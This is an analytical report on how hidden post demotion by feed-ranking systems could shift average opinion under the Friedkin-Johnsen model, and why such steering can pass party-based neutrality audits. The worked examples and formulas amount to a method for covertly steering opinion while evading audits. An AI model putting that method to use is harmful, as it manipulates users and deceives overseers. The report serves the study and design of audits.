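# Detecting Hidden Opinion Steering by Feed-Ranking AI: What the Friedkin-Johnsen Model Implies for Neutrality Audits

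## Opinion networks, ranked feeds and neutrality checks

Feed ranking is the process by which a social media platform chooses which posts to show a reader and in what order. People form their opinions partly from what they read, so whoever controls the ranking can in principle move opinions without writing or altering any posts. Many users suspect platforms of doing this to favor one political side. The usual test is a neutrality check, which is an audit of whether the ranking rules, or the rates at which the platform hides posts, treat political groups alike. Whether such a check can detect steering depends on how hiding posts changes opinions, and working that out requires a model of how people influence each other. In the Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ) model, each person repeatedly averages a fixed innate opinion with the opinions they see. The model is simple enough that the outcome can be written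 as a formula.

### How a platform builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient case because it has published much of its ranking code, first in 2023 and again in 2025 and 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its inputs and describes four stages. When a reader opens the For You timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the reader follows and accounts the reader doesn't. (The 2023 version gathered roughly 1,500, about half of them from followed accounts, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).) A machine-learning model scores each candidate. Filters, some before the scoring and some after it, remove posts that are too old, that the reader has already seen or that carry a safety flag. The system then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and account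 suggestions.

Most of the selection happens during scoring. The model estimates how likely a given reader is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on (fifteen kinds of engagement in the 2025 code), and the score is a sum of those probabilities, weighted by values the platform sets. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that X's published weights of August 2026 cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. A 2 percent chance of a reply therefore adds 0.10 points to a post's score, down from 0.27. The system then applies multipliers to the score. Under the defaults in the 2025 code, a reply from an account the reader doesn't follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, of its score, though the settings X runs may override these defaults.

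The newer code follows the same plan. According to X (2026), a model based on Grok, the company's language model, predicts each reader's reactions to a post. The system combines these predictions into a weighted sum, in which blocks, mutes and reports count against the post. It keeps only the top-scoring candidates, then filters out deleted posts, spam and violence.

Readers look mostly at the top of a list, so small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). A multiplier of 0.95 on one author's posts, easy to overlook in a configuration file, can determine whether a reader ever sees a post near the feed's cutoff.

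### Removing, demoting and shadow banning

A platform can demote a post instead of deleting it for everyone. Anyone who looks for the post can still find it, but the platform offers it to fewer people. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, calls this "reduction" and lists the places in the pipeline where it can happen. The platform can leave the post out of the candidate pool, so that it never appears in the feed, or it can lower the post's rank. It can also do either of these for only some readers, for example by age or region. Hiding by reader gives the finest control, since the same post can reach one part of an author's audience and miss another.

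Shadow banning means reducing the reach of an author's posts without telling the author. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) repeats a classification into four types: ghost bans, which hide a post from everyone but its author; search bans; bans from search suggestions; and "downtiering", which is algorithmic demotion. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) observes that platforms usually demote posts without notifying the author or viewers. Platforms have tended to acknowledge automatic moderation while denying that they shadow ban, a pattern already recorded in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020). Some demotion is open, however. Reddit "quarantines" some of its forums, keeping their posts off the front page and out of search results for non-subscribers, and Gillespie finds it more forthcoming about this than YouTube or Facebook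 are about their own demotions.

The fact that a platform hides posts, even political ones, is not evidence of steering. Facebook announced its demotion policy in 2018 and YouTube followed in January 2019, both after about two years of criticism for amplifying misinformation. YouTube's examples were phony miracle cures, flat-earth videos and blatantly false claims about historic events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Platforms had long used the same tools against spam, clickbait and duplicates. Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, describe a heated political dispute in which a platform might limit the most inflammatory posts to prevent violence, even though no single post breaks a rule.

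That fact is also hard to establish from outside. Users can notice a deleted post or a suspended account, but a demoted post stays where it was and reaches fewer readers. In *An end to shadow banning?*, Leerssen treats this as the defining feature of shadow banning, since the people affected cannot detect it. Gillespie adds that there is no "normal" reach to compare with, because tomorrow's audience for a post depends partly on who happens to see it today. Users still guess, and *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which a drop in engagement was the most common way people diagnosed their own shadow ban, at 44 percent. The paper's own comparison of political accounts on TikTok found no moderate or large suppression of reach, so such guesses are weak evidence.

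### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, with one political pole at each end. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 that opinions on such a scale move in steps, and Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, give the rule in essentially this form:

z_i(t+1) = (1 − λ_i) s_i + λ_i Σ_j w_ij z_j(t)

Here s_i is person i's innate opinion, a fixed view that i stays partly anchored to. The expressed opinion z_i(t) is the view i holds and posts at step t, and it starts equal to s_i. The susceptibility λ_i, between 0 and 1, is the share of i's opinion that comes from others. The influence weight w_ij is the share of reader i's attention that goes to author j, and each reader's weights add up to 1. The sum on the right is therefore the average opinion in i's feed, weighted by the attention i gives each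 author.

Take three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, with innate opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and a susceptibility of 0.5 each. Ada and Cleo read only Ben. Ben divides his attention equally between the two of them, so at the first step his feed averages 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and his new opinion is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.475.

By the same arithmetic, Ada moves from 0.2 to 0.3 and Cleo from 0.9 to 0.65. At the second step everybody reads these new opinions, and Ben falls back to 0.4375. The changes get smaller with each step, and Ada, Ben and Cleo end up at 0.325, 0.45 and 0.675.

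Those final values are the equilibrium, the opinions at which the repeated averaging settles. There is no need to run the steps to find them. Write the opinions as lists (vectors) z and s, put the susceptibilities on the diagonal of a matrix Λ and the influence weights in a matrix W, and let I be the identity matrix. At equilibrium one more step changes nothing, so z = (I − Λ)s + ΛWz. Solving for z gives

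z = (I − ΛW)^(-1)(I − Λ)s.

The inverse equals the infinite sum I + ΛW + (ΛW)² + …. The first term adds a person's own anchor, the second adds the anchors of the authors that person reads, the third adds the anchors of the authors those authors read, and so on, with later terms shrinking toward zero. Each equilibrium opinion is thus a weighted average of everybody's innate opinions. Ben's is two thirds his own innate opinion and one sixth each of Ada's and Cleo's. His own share is larger than one half, even though his susceptibility is 0.5, because part of his opinion comes back to him through Ada and Cleo.

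The formula is valid, and the steps converge to its result from any starting point, when the spectral radius of ΛW (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. This condition holds if everyone has some anchor, that is, λ_i < 1 for all i. In *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026), who use "stubbornness", 1 − λ_i, in place of susceptibility, require only one anchored person when chains of readers link everyone to everyone. The condition fails when there is a group of people whom Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, call oblivious. These people have no anchor of their own, and no anchored person influences them, even indirectly. The group's final opinions depend on its starting opinions, and they may never settle.

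In the Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ) model, people bring s and λ with them, while the platform has a good deal of control over W. In simulations with the model on real networks, Biondi and colleagues reversed the majority at equilibrium by adding well-chosen follow links, never more than 27 percent of the number already there, without changing any innate opinion or susceptibility. A visibility policy also changes W, but by hiding posts rather than adding links. It sets the share of each author's posts that the platform hides from each reader, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Real feeds break several of the model's assumptions, not least because a few people do most of the posting and the rest mainly read, but if those assumptions held, the model would predict exactly what a change of feed would do.

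Two other models come up often and give different answers. The DeGroot model is the FJ model without the anchor, so everyone has λ_i = 1 and averages what they read. On most networks this ends in consensus, which Chen and Zaman count as a flaw, since polarization on real networks persists. The survey by Shirzadi and colleagues gives the exact conditions for consensus, one of which is that the network is aperiodic. Ada, Ben and Cleo's network fails this condition, and without anchors Ben would keep swapping opinions with the other two forever. If each of them also gave a tenth of their attention to their own previous view, all three would end at 0.475. In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own. With a limit of 0.3, Ben at 0.4 and Cleo at 0.9 ignore each other, so Ada and Ben draw together and Cleo never moves.

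For studying steering, the most important difference between the FJ and bounded-confidence models is how they treat distant opinions. In the FJ model, an author's pull on a reader grows with the distance between their opinions, so hiding a distant author's posts may have a large direct effect on the reader. Under bounded confidence, an author beyond the confidence limit has no pull on the reader, so hiding that author's posts has no direct effect. A result about one model may therefore not hold in the other.

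### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a feed neutral may mean any of three things, and an audit that establishes one does not establish the others.

People who call a ranking system neutral may mean that none of its written rules names a political side. In X's 2025 code, for example, the Grok layer, when switched on, labels posts as left, right or neutral. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the release that uses the label; the code only logs how many posts of each kind a viewer received. That is reassuring about the rules, but it leaves the ranking model unexamined, because a trained model consists of learned numbers, not written rules that could name a side. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* raises this objection to a newer release, arguing that certain preferences visible in earlier code are now inside the trained model, which has learned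 to favour whatever draws a reaction.

Or they may mean equal rates, where the platform hides the same share of each side's posts, say 8 percent of those by left-leaning authors and 8 percent of those by right-leaning ones. This definition is attractive because an auditor with the right records can check it by counting, though the auditor still has to choose whether to count posts or views of posts, and over what period. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that enforcing fairness in each recommendation may not secure it over a longer period, because feedback between users and the ranking can bring the disparities back. A count by party also treats every hidden post as equally important, regardless of who would have read it.

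The most demanding sense of neutrality is neutral effect, meaning that the policy leaves opinions where they would otherwise have been. In the FJ model, one can check this directly by computing the equilibrium with and without the policy and comparing, for instance, the average opinion in each. Outside the model, it is harder to choose a baseline, which could be a chronological feed or the usual engagement ranking without the demotions. In *An end to shadow banning?*, Leerssen defines demotion as an after-the-fact adjustment to an engagement-based score, so the score before the adjustment can at least serve as a baseline. But Leerssen acknowledges that ranking power also works through the design of the ranking as a whole. A platform that built its slant into the engagement weights and adjusted nothing afterwards would pass this test.

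A policy can pass the wording and rate tests and still favour one side, even if nobody intends it. *Opinion influence and evolution in social networks* (2017), which uses a model of randomly interacting agents rather than FJ, considers a platform that shows people fewer of their friends' political posts during an election campaign, whatever side the posts take. In that model, the expected number of supporters of each side stays the same, but random swings become smaller, so the party in the lead becomes harder to catch. A policy can also favour one side by design. In simulations with a bounded-confidence model, Chen and Zaman computed policies to push opinion one way and found that the results could look politically neutral.

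The question is whether a platform can also do this under the FJ model, keeping its rules free of any mention of party and hiding both sides' posts at equal rates while still moving the average opinion in a direction it chooses. If it can, a second question is who could detect it. Someone whose post is hidden sees only a smaller audience, each reader sees only one feed, and an auditor who has counted hidden posts by party has no record of anyone's resulting opinions.

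## How hiding posts shifts opinions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model

When a platform hides an author's posts from one reader, that reader's opinion shifts, which then shifts the opinions of people who read that reader's posts. In the Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ) model, the total effect on the average opinion is roughly a product of four numbers. Anyone who knows the network, the susceptibilities and the current opinions can compute this effect for every pair of reader and author before hiding any posts.

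### The effect of one change

Suppose a small weight ε in reader i's feed moves from author j to some other source k, so that w_ij falls by ε, w_ik rises by ε and all other weights stay the same. Call the old equilibrium z and the new one z′. Both satisfy the equilibrium equation, z with the old weights and z′ with the new ones. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

z′ − z = ΛW(z′ − z) + p.

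Here p is a list of zeros except for its i-th entry, which is λ_i ε (z′_k − z′_j). This entry is the direct push on reader i: the average opinion in i's feed changes by ε (z′_k − z′_j), and i takes on a share λ_i of that change. The term ΛW(z′ − z) is the movement that people pick up from the authors they read. Solving for the difference gives z′ − z = (I − ΛW)^(-1) p, and the average of its entries is

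change in average opinion = c_i λ_i ε (z′_k − z′_j).

The number c_i is reader i's leverage, which is how far the average opinion of the network moves per unit of outside push on i's opinion. All n leverages come from one system of linear equations,

(I − ΛW)^T c = (1/n)1,

in which T swaps the rows and columns of the matrix and the bare 1 stands for a list of n ones.

So far the result is exact, but it contains the new opinions, which nobody has before solving the changed model. If ε is small, the new opinions are close to the old ones, and the old ones will do:

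change in average opinion ≈ c_i λ_i ε (z_k − z_j).

The weight ε is the share of reader i's attention that moves from author j to source k. If i gives j a fifth of their attention and the platform hides half of j's posts from i, then ε is 0.1. Hiding an author to whom the reader gives little attention therefore changes almost nothing. The sign of z_k − z_j determines the direction of the change, so the average rises when k's opinion is higher on the scale than j's. The susceptibility λ_i scales the change down, so a reader with λ_i = 0.1 takes on only a tenth of the change in their feed.

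For a single person i, the system of equations gives the leverage c_i = 1/n + Σ_r λ_r w_ri c_r. The first term is i's own share of the average. The sum adds a contribution from each person r who reads i, which is larger if r is more susceptible, gives i more attention, and has higher leverage. Someone whom nobody reads has a leverage of exactly 1/n.

In the formula, the effect of hiding posts on the average opinion depends on the influence of the reader whose feed changes, not the influence of the author whose posts are hidden. Hiding a celebrity's posts from someone who has no readers can move the average by at most 1/n, while hiding an obscure friend's posts from the celebrity could move it much further.

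*Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2023) derives an approximate formula with the same structure for the opposite operation, in which an attacker pushes extra posts into a target's feed and every other author's share shrinks in proportion. The gap in this version is the attacker's opinion minus the average opinion already in the target's feed. The formula closely matched full simulations on networks of 553, 679 and 4,039 users. It implies that an attacker who wants to raise the total should amplify the people with the highest expressed opinions and target susceptible, widely influential people whose feeds currently have a low average opinion.

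### Where the freed attention goes

Hiding a post frees some attention, and the formula's result depends on where that attention goes. Several destinations are possible, and they can give opposite answers.

The attention may go back to the reader's own current opinion, as when someone sees fewer posts and changes their mind less. Then k is the reader, and the gap becomes z_i − z_j, which is the negative of the author's pull (the author's opinion minus the reader's). To raise the average, the platform would hide authors whose pull is negative.

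The attention may instead go to the other posts in the feed. The source k is then the average opinion of the remaining authors, and the reader's own opinion no longer affects the gap. Hiding the same author can therefore lower or raise the average opinion, depending on where the attention goes. Suppose a reader at 0.3 has a feed with one author at 0.5 and another at 0.8, and the platform hides the author at 0.5. If the attention returns to the reader, the gap is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the average opinion falls. If the attention goes to the author at 0.8, the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and the average opinion rises.

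In some versions of the model, the update rule determines how hiding an author redistributes influence. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, update each opinion as (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij), where the weights need not add up to 1. Cutting one weight without raising another shrinks the denominator, so the innate opinion and the remaining authors gain influence in proportion to their existing shares. With two authors of weight 1 each, the innate opinion and both authors have a third each. Hiding one author leaves the innate opinion and the other author with half each.

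A ranked feed normally replaces a hidden post with the next one in the queue, so the attention the hidden post would have received probably goes mostly to other posts. But a reader who finds the feed duller may also spend less time on it. Two calculations of the same visibility policy can disagree just because they make different assumptions about where that attention goes, and a calculation that doesn't state its assumption is hard to interpret.

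### A four-user network

In a small example, four users, A, B, C and D, have innate opinions of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and each has a susceptibility of 1/2. They are arranged in a line. A reads only B, B reads A and C equally, C reads B and D equally, and D reads only C. Each user's final opinion is closer to the middle than their innate opinion, and the average final opinion is 0.500.

Suppose the platform hides A's posts from B and C's posts from D, and each reader gives the freed attention to their own current opinion. The mirror policy hides D's posts from C and B's posts from A. Under both policies, one hidden author is in the lower half of the scale and the other is in the upper half.

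| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate opinions | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Equilibrium, nothing hidden | 0.185 | 0.370 | 0.630 | 0.815 | 0.500 |
| Equilibrium, hiding A from B and C from D | 0.227 | 0.455 | 0.697 | 1.000 | 0.595 |
| Equilibrium, hiding D from C and B from A | 0.000 | 0.303 | 0.545 | 0.773 | 0.405 |

The average rises by 0.095 under the first policy and falls by 0.095 under its mirror image. The first policy raises the average because each hidden author was pulling the reader's opinion down. A is below B, and C, although in the upper half of the scale, is below D. Steering depends on the author's position relative to the particular reader, not on which half of the scale the author is in.

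The first policy doesn't change the feeds of A or C, but A's opinion still moves from 0.185 to 0.227 and C's from 0.630 to 0.697. This spillover occurs because A reads B, whose opinion has moved up, and C reads both B and D.

The leverages are 0.4 for A and D and 0.6 for B and C. B's, for instance, is 0.25 for B's own share of the average, plus 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 by way of A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 by way of C. With these numbers the approximate formula gives

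- hiding A from B: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.370 − 0.185) = 0.028
- hiding C from D: 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 × (0.815 − 0.630) = 0.037

The predicted rise is therefore 0.065. If opinions never spread beyond the two readers, both leverages would be 0.25 and the predicted rise would be 0.035, so nearly half of the predicted rise comes from opinions spreading to other people.

The exact rise is 0.095, almost one and a half times the prediction. The prediction is too low because the formula uses the gaps between opinions before posts are hidden, and these gaps widen afterwards. A's posts no longer influence B, so B drifts away from A and the distance between them grows from 0.185 to 0.227. D has nobody left to read and returns to the innate opinion of 1, which increases the distance between D and C to 0.303. Putting the new gaps into the exact version of the formula gives 0.15 × 0.227 + 0.2 × 0.303 = 0.095.

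The error is large because the policy removes half of B's feed and all of D's. If the platform hid only a tenth of the same posts, the formula would predict a rise of 0.0065, close to the exact 0.0067. The approximation is therefore good for the light demotion that a platform could hope to keep unnoticed. In this example of heavy hiding, it gives the correct direction but understates the size of the rise.

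Where the freed attention goes matters here too. If B gives the attention taken from A to C instead (D still has nothing else to read), the average ends at 0.625, not 0.595. If B's freed attention goes to B's innate opinion, the average ends at 0.581. The choice can also determine whether B crosses the midpoint of 0.5. In the 0.595 case, B stays below it at 0.455 and two users remain on each side, as before the hiding, so a policy can move the average a good deal without changing anyone's side. In the 0.625 case, B ends at 0.524, and three of the four users are on the upper side.

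### What researchers have steered with the model

In most research on control in the FJ model, the controller can do more than hide posts, which limits what an auditor can learn about shadow banning from these studies. The largest effects come from adding exposure.

Biondi and colleagues reversed the majority in simulations by adding follow links that pushed the median opinion across 0.5. They proved that finding the best set of links is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every network. This holds even when all innate opinions are 0 or 1 and everyone is equally susceptible. But a steerer doesn't need the best set. On Polblogs, a network of 1,224 American political blogs, one of their approximate methods reversed the majority by adding about 11 percent more links. A Reddit network needed no more than 5 percent, and the highest figure was 27 percent, for a Twitter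 network.

These successes depend on favorable conditions. In their simulations, Biondi and colleagues set everyone's susceptibility to a high value, 0.8, and assumed that every user accepts every suggested link. When they made central users on the Twitter network the most susceptible, no method reached the target, because the people who held the favored view were central and their opinions now moved much of the way toward their neighbors' opinions. They left removing links for future work.

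Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design*, show that such calculations can scale to networks with millions of members. Their algorithm adjusts influence weights in steps. At each step, it finds the effect of every adjustable weight by solving one extra linear system, instead of one per weight. Their largest test used a citation network of 3,079,007 articles as a stand-in for a social network, with a random opinion of −1 or 1 for each user. The algorithm set how much content from a neutral news agency to add to each feed, within a budget, which meant optimizing about 3 million variables. Polarization, measured as the average squared opinion, fell by 38.6 percent, and the calculation took about eleven minutes on a desktop graphics card. This test also added exposure, and it aimed to bring opinions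 together rather than move them to one side. Still, it shows that computing time wouldn't stop a large platform from optimizing feeds person by person.

A timeline can count as added exposure. *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates* (2024) represents a ranked timeline as links added to the follow network, and these may far outnumber the original links.

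Other studies raise some weights in existing feeds and lower others. Chitra and Musco add a "network administrator" to the FJ model who adjusts the weights so that users see more of the people they agree with, while each user's total interaction stays the same. They tested this on a Twitter network of 548 users discussing an election in Delhi and a Reddit network of 556 users interested in politics. When the administrator could change the weights by up to half of their overall size, polarization (here the variance of opinions) rose about 60-fold on Twitter and about 700-fold on Reddit.

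Chitra and Musco argue that those multiples arise because networks like these are in a "fragile consensus", where a few ties between opposed groups keep opinions close together. They analyze two groups of n people each, with innate opinions of 1 and −1 and an average of x ties per person to the other group. Polarization in the averaged network is 2n/(2x + 1)², against a maximum of 2n. With five such ties per person, polarization is under 1 percent of the maximum, and with two it is 4 percent, almost five times as much. Removing ties can therefore raise polarization without any weight increasing, even if the ties are removed at random.

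Kühne and colleagues reran the reweighting problem on the Reddit data and found that the administrator's method wrongly assumes, at each round, that opinions will stay fixed when the weights change. With two connected users at 1 and 0, the method weakens their tie to reduce disagreement, but their opinions then drift apart and disagreement rises. An algorithm that accounts for this drift strengthens the tie instead. On Reddit, that algorithm cut both polarization and disagreement by more than a fifth, while the administrator's method raised both by more than 40 percent. The approximate formula falls short in the four-user network for the same reason.

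None of this reweighting moved the average opinion, and in these tests it couldn't have. Chitra and Musco give each tie one strength that applies in both directions, as do Kühne and colleagues for the Reddit data. In their version of the model, the average expressed opinion then equals the average innate opinion, whatever the weights. Two connected people pull each other's opinions equally hard in opposite directions, and a pull of a given strength has the same effect on the average whoever receives it, so the two pulls cancel.

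Steering the average therefore requires some asymmetry, which the platform can create by choosing which posts to hide from each reader. For example, it can hide A's posts from B while still showing B's posts to A. In the four-user network, this one-way hiding has a predicted effect of +0.028, compared with −0.009 when A and B are hidden from each other. The effects of hiding in each direction don't cancel completely because A gives B more attention than B gives A. An auditor who checks only whether two groups still see each other, and not who sees whom, could miss the one-way hiding that steers the average.

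Other studies change users' stubbornness or innate opinions instead of their feeds. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) moves the median opinion by changing how stubborn selected users are, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible result unless P = NP. *Opinion Optimization in Directed Social Networks* (2023) lowers the average opinion by setting the innate opinions of a few users to 0. The average is a weighted sum of innate opinions, so the best users to change are those with the largest product of weight and innate opinion. Random sampling estimates the weights fast enough for large networks. In the notation used here, each user's weight is c_i(1 − λ_i), which is again the user's leverage. Averages are much easier to steer than majorities because a small change to a feed has a calculable effect on the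 average even if nobody crosses the midpoint.

All the results so far are for the FJ model, and other models can give opposite results. *Opinion Dynamics with Backfire Effect and Biased Assimilation* (2019) models people who discount or react against opposing views. On a small friendship network, deleting the tie between the two most strongly positive friends raised the consensus more than deleting any other single tie. In the FJ model, deleting such a tie has little effect because the two friends' opinions are close.

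### How much the platform needs to know

The formula seems to require everyone's opinion, which no platform has. In *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023) studied what an attacker can do knowing only who is connected to whom. The attacker picks a small number of users and sets their innate opinions to 1, aiming to create as much discord as possible. In experiments on real networks, this attacker caused about as much disagreement as one who also knew all the opinions. The paper also gives a guarantee for the case where opinions start close together, when a few extreme users stand out most.

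This doesn't carry over directly, since Tu and colleagues change opinions rather than links, and discord has no direction. Someone who wants to move the average one way must know which way each hidden author pulls. In the formula, leverage depends only on the network and the susceptibilities, so a platform can find the readers with the most leverage without knowing any opinions. It then needs only the sign of each gap and a rough idea of its size. If it gets the sign wrong, hiding the posts moves the average the wrong way. A classifier that labels posts as left, right or neutral, like the one in X's 2025 code, could often supply the sign when author and reader are on opposite sides. For a pair like C and D, who are on the same side, the platform would need a finer estimate.

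Susceptibilities are harder to obtain because they describe how people would react, not what they post. A platform can partly overcome this by observing reactions. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) describes an earlier design for FJ networks that adjusts its recommendations as click data comes in. The design was intended to balance engagement against polarization, but the same feedback could serve other goals.

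### What hiding cannot do

In the model, even a platform with complete knowledge can shift opinions only within limits if all it can do is hide posts. Each person's equilibrium opinion is a weighted average of the innate opinions in the network. Hiding posts changes the weights, but they can't become negative and still sum to 1, so nobody can end up above the highest innate opinion or below the lowest. In the example, D reaches 1.000 and can go no higher. If everyone's innate opinion lies between 0.4 and 0.6, hiding posts can't move anyone's equilibrium opinion outside that range.

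Anchoring sets a tighter limit for each person. Person i's innate opinion always has a weight of at least 1 − λ_i, so their expressed opinion can't rise above (1 − λ_i)s_i + λ_i s_max, where s_max is the highest innate opinion in the network. In the four-user network, this caps A at 0.5 and the average at 0.75. With a susceptibility of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the cap on the average would be 0.55. Much of the steering effect in simulations therefore comes from the assumed susceptibility.

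Hiding usually falls short of even this cap, because it can only redistribute attention among the authors a reader already follows and the reader's own opinion. For example, B never reads D, and hiding posts cannot change that. In the example network, the policy that raises the average opinion most hides every author whose opinion is lower than the reader's, so it hides A from B, B from C and C from D. The average rises to 0.625 if the freed attention returns to the reader's own opinion, and to 0.677 if it goes to other posts where there are any. A platform that can also insert posts from authors the reader doesn't follow can shift opinions further.

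The shift also fades once the hiding stops and the original weights are restored, and opinions return to the original equilibrium as long as the anchoring condition from the previous section holds. If the platform in the example stops hiding posts when the average opinion is 0.595, the average falls to 0.543 after one step, 0.522 after two and 0.511 after three. More susceptible people return more slowly. After each step, the largest individual deviation from equilibrium is at most its previous size multiplied by the highest susceptibility in the network. If that susceptibility is 0.9, up to 90% of the deviation may remain after a step. The model doesn't fix how many days a step takes.

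The effect of a temporary policy fades because the model assumes that innate opinions never change. The DeGroot model has no fixed innate opinions to pull people back, so a temporary policy can change opinions permanently. Something similar would happen if people gradually adopted their expressed opinions as their own. Experiments on X, discussed later with the randomized audits, bear on whether real opinions return to where they were. Even a temporary shift can affect a vote if it lasts until election day.

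## Why a steering policy can pass a neutrality check

In the four-user network, A and B are left (opinions below 0.5), and C and D are right (above 0.5). In the Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ) model, hiding A from B and C from D raises the average opinion from 0.500 to 0.595, and the mirror policy lowers it to 0.405. An auditor who knows that the platform is running one of these two policies can't tell which from most of the usual counts.

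### Checking two opposite policies

| | Average rises to 0.595 | Average falls to 0.405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform hides | A from B, C from D | D from C, B from A |
| Authors hidden | one left, one right | one left, one right |
| Readers affected | one left, one right | one left, one right |
| Follow links affected | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Posts hidden across sides | none | none |
| Audience lost by left and right authors | 25% and 50% | 50% and 25% |
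| Average stance of hidden posts | 0.407 | 0.593 |
| Pull of each hidden author on the reader | −0.185, −0.185 | +0.185, +0.185 |

The four checks below the policy descriptions give identical results for both policies. Each policy hides one author and changes one reader's feed on each side. Neither removes any contact between left and right, because every hidden post was from someone on the reader's own side.

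The two columns match because flipping the opinion scale turns the first policy into the second. Biondi and colleagues show that replacing every innate opinion s with 1 − s changes every equilibrium opinion z to 1 − z, and the four-user network looks the same from either end. A measure of imbalance between the sides changes sign under the flip, so if it is zero for one policy, it must be zero for the other, even though the two policies shift the average opinion by equal amounts in opposite directions.

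The audience count differs between the two policies, but an auditor would probably infer the wrong direction from it. The left and the right each start with an audience equal to two readers' full attention. The policy that raises the average, moving opinion to the right, takes half of B's attention away from A and all of D's attention away from C, so the right loses twice as much audience as the left. A platform could also make these losses equal. Hiding all of A's posts from B but only half of C's posts from D removes exactly a quarter of each side's audience, and the average still rises, to 0.556. The mirror-image policy lowers it to 0.444.

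The last two rows show the average stance of the hidden posts. Counting each hidden author once, it is 0.407 when the average opinion rises and 0.593 when the average opinion falls. Weighting by the attention lost narrows the difference, giving 0.481 and 0.519. An auditor can compute these figures without knowing who the readers were, but leaving out the readers makes the check unreliable. If the platform hides only C's posts from D, the hidden posts have a stance of 0.630, which looks like a bias against the right. But the average opinion moves right, to 0.564, because D no longer reads anyone more moderate.

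The pull gives the right answer in that case too, since C is below D, but it doesn't account for each reader's leverage. The platform could hide all of A's posts from B and half of B's posts from A. This removes a downward pull on B and an upward pull on A, equal in size and affecting the same amount of attention. The average still rises to 0.515 because B has more leverage than A. The sign of the pull is the best of these checks, but a careful steerer could balance the signs and still have a small effect.

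### A year of simulated shadow banning

The finding that a steering policy can look neutral comes from Chen and Zaman, whose simulations use a bounded-confidence model, not the FJ model. Nobody in it has an innate opinion to return to. When an author posts, each follower within 0.1 of the author's opinion moves toward it by 0.3 percent of the gap, and followers further away ignore the post. Over many posts, reader i's opinion changes at the rate

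dz_i/dt = 0.003 × Σ_j r_j (1 − u_ij)(z_j − z_i),

where the sum covers the authors j whom i follows and who are within 0.1 of i. Here r_j is the number of posts j writes per day and u_ij is the share of them that the platform hides from i. Nothing replaces a hidden post. This matches the FJ case in which the freed attention returns to the reader's own opinion.

The platform chooses what to hide once a day. The rate at which the average opinion changes is a sum with one term for each follow link, and each u_ij affects only its own term. To raise the average as fast as possible under a limit on total hiding, the platform hides posts on the links that pull readers' opinions down most strongly, working down the ranking until it reaches the limit. Chen and Zaman write this as a linear program, which standard software can solve for very large networks. The method is greedy, meaning that it maximizes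 only the current day's rate of change. Planning the whole year at once could involve billions of variables on a full platform. The daily calculation also gives every reader equal weight, so it ignores spillover.

Chen and Zaman ran it on two sets of Twitter data. One contains 2.4 million tweets by 77,563 people about the second 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains 2.3 million tweets by 40,456 people about the Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests), the French protest movement that began over fuel prices in 2018. A neural network scored each tweet from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning pro-Trump or pro-Gilets Jaunes, and a user's opinion was the average score of their tweets. Chen and Zaman drew 15,000 users with opinions at or below 0.5 and 15,000 with opinions above 0.5 from each set. The resulting 30,000-user networks have 844,563 follow links for the debate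 and 1,084,678 for the Gilets Jaunes.

The simulated platform could hide everything on a single link, but hiding averaged over all links could not exceed 5 percent. On the election network, this is enough to cut about 42,000 links completely. Chen and Zaman base the limit partly on an audit of real shadow banning. An early report of that audit, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), found that 6.2 percent of 41,092 accounts had faced at least one of four restrictions at some point during a year. The simulation is more aggressive than the similar percentages imply. An account restricted for a single day counts toward the 6.2 percent, while the simulated platform uses its 5 percent every day and chooses how much to hide on each link. The limit also applies to links and not to posts, so a policy that targets links from prolific authors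 can hide well over 5 percent of what people would have read.

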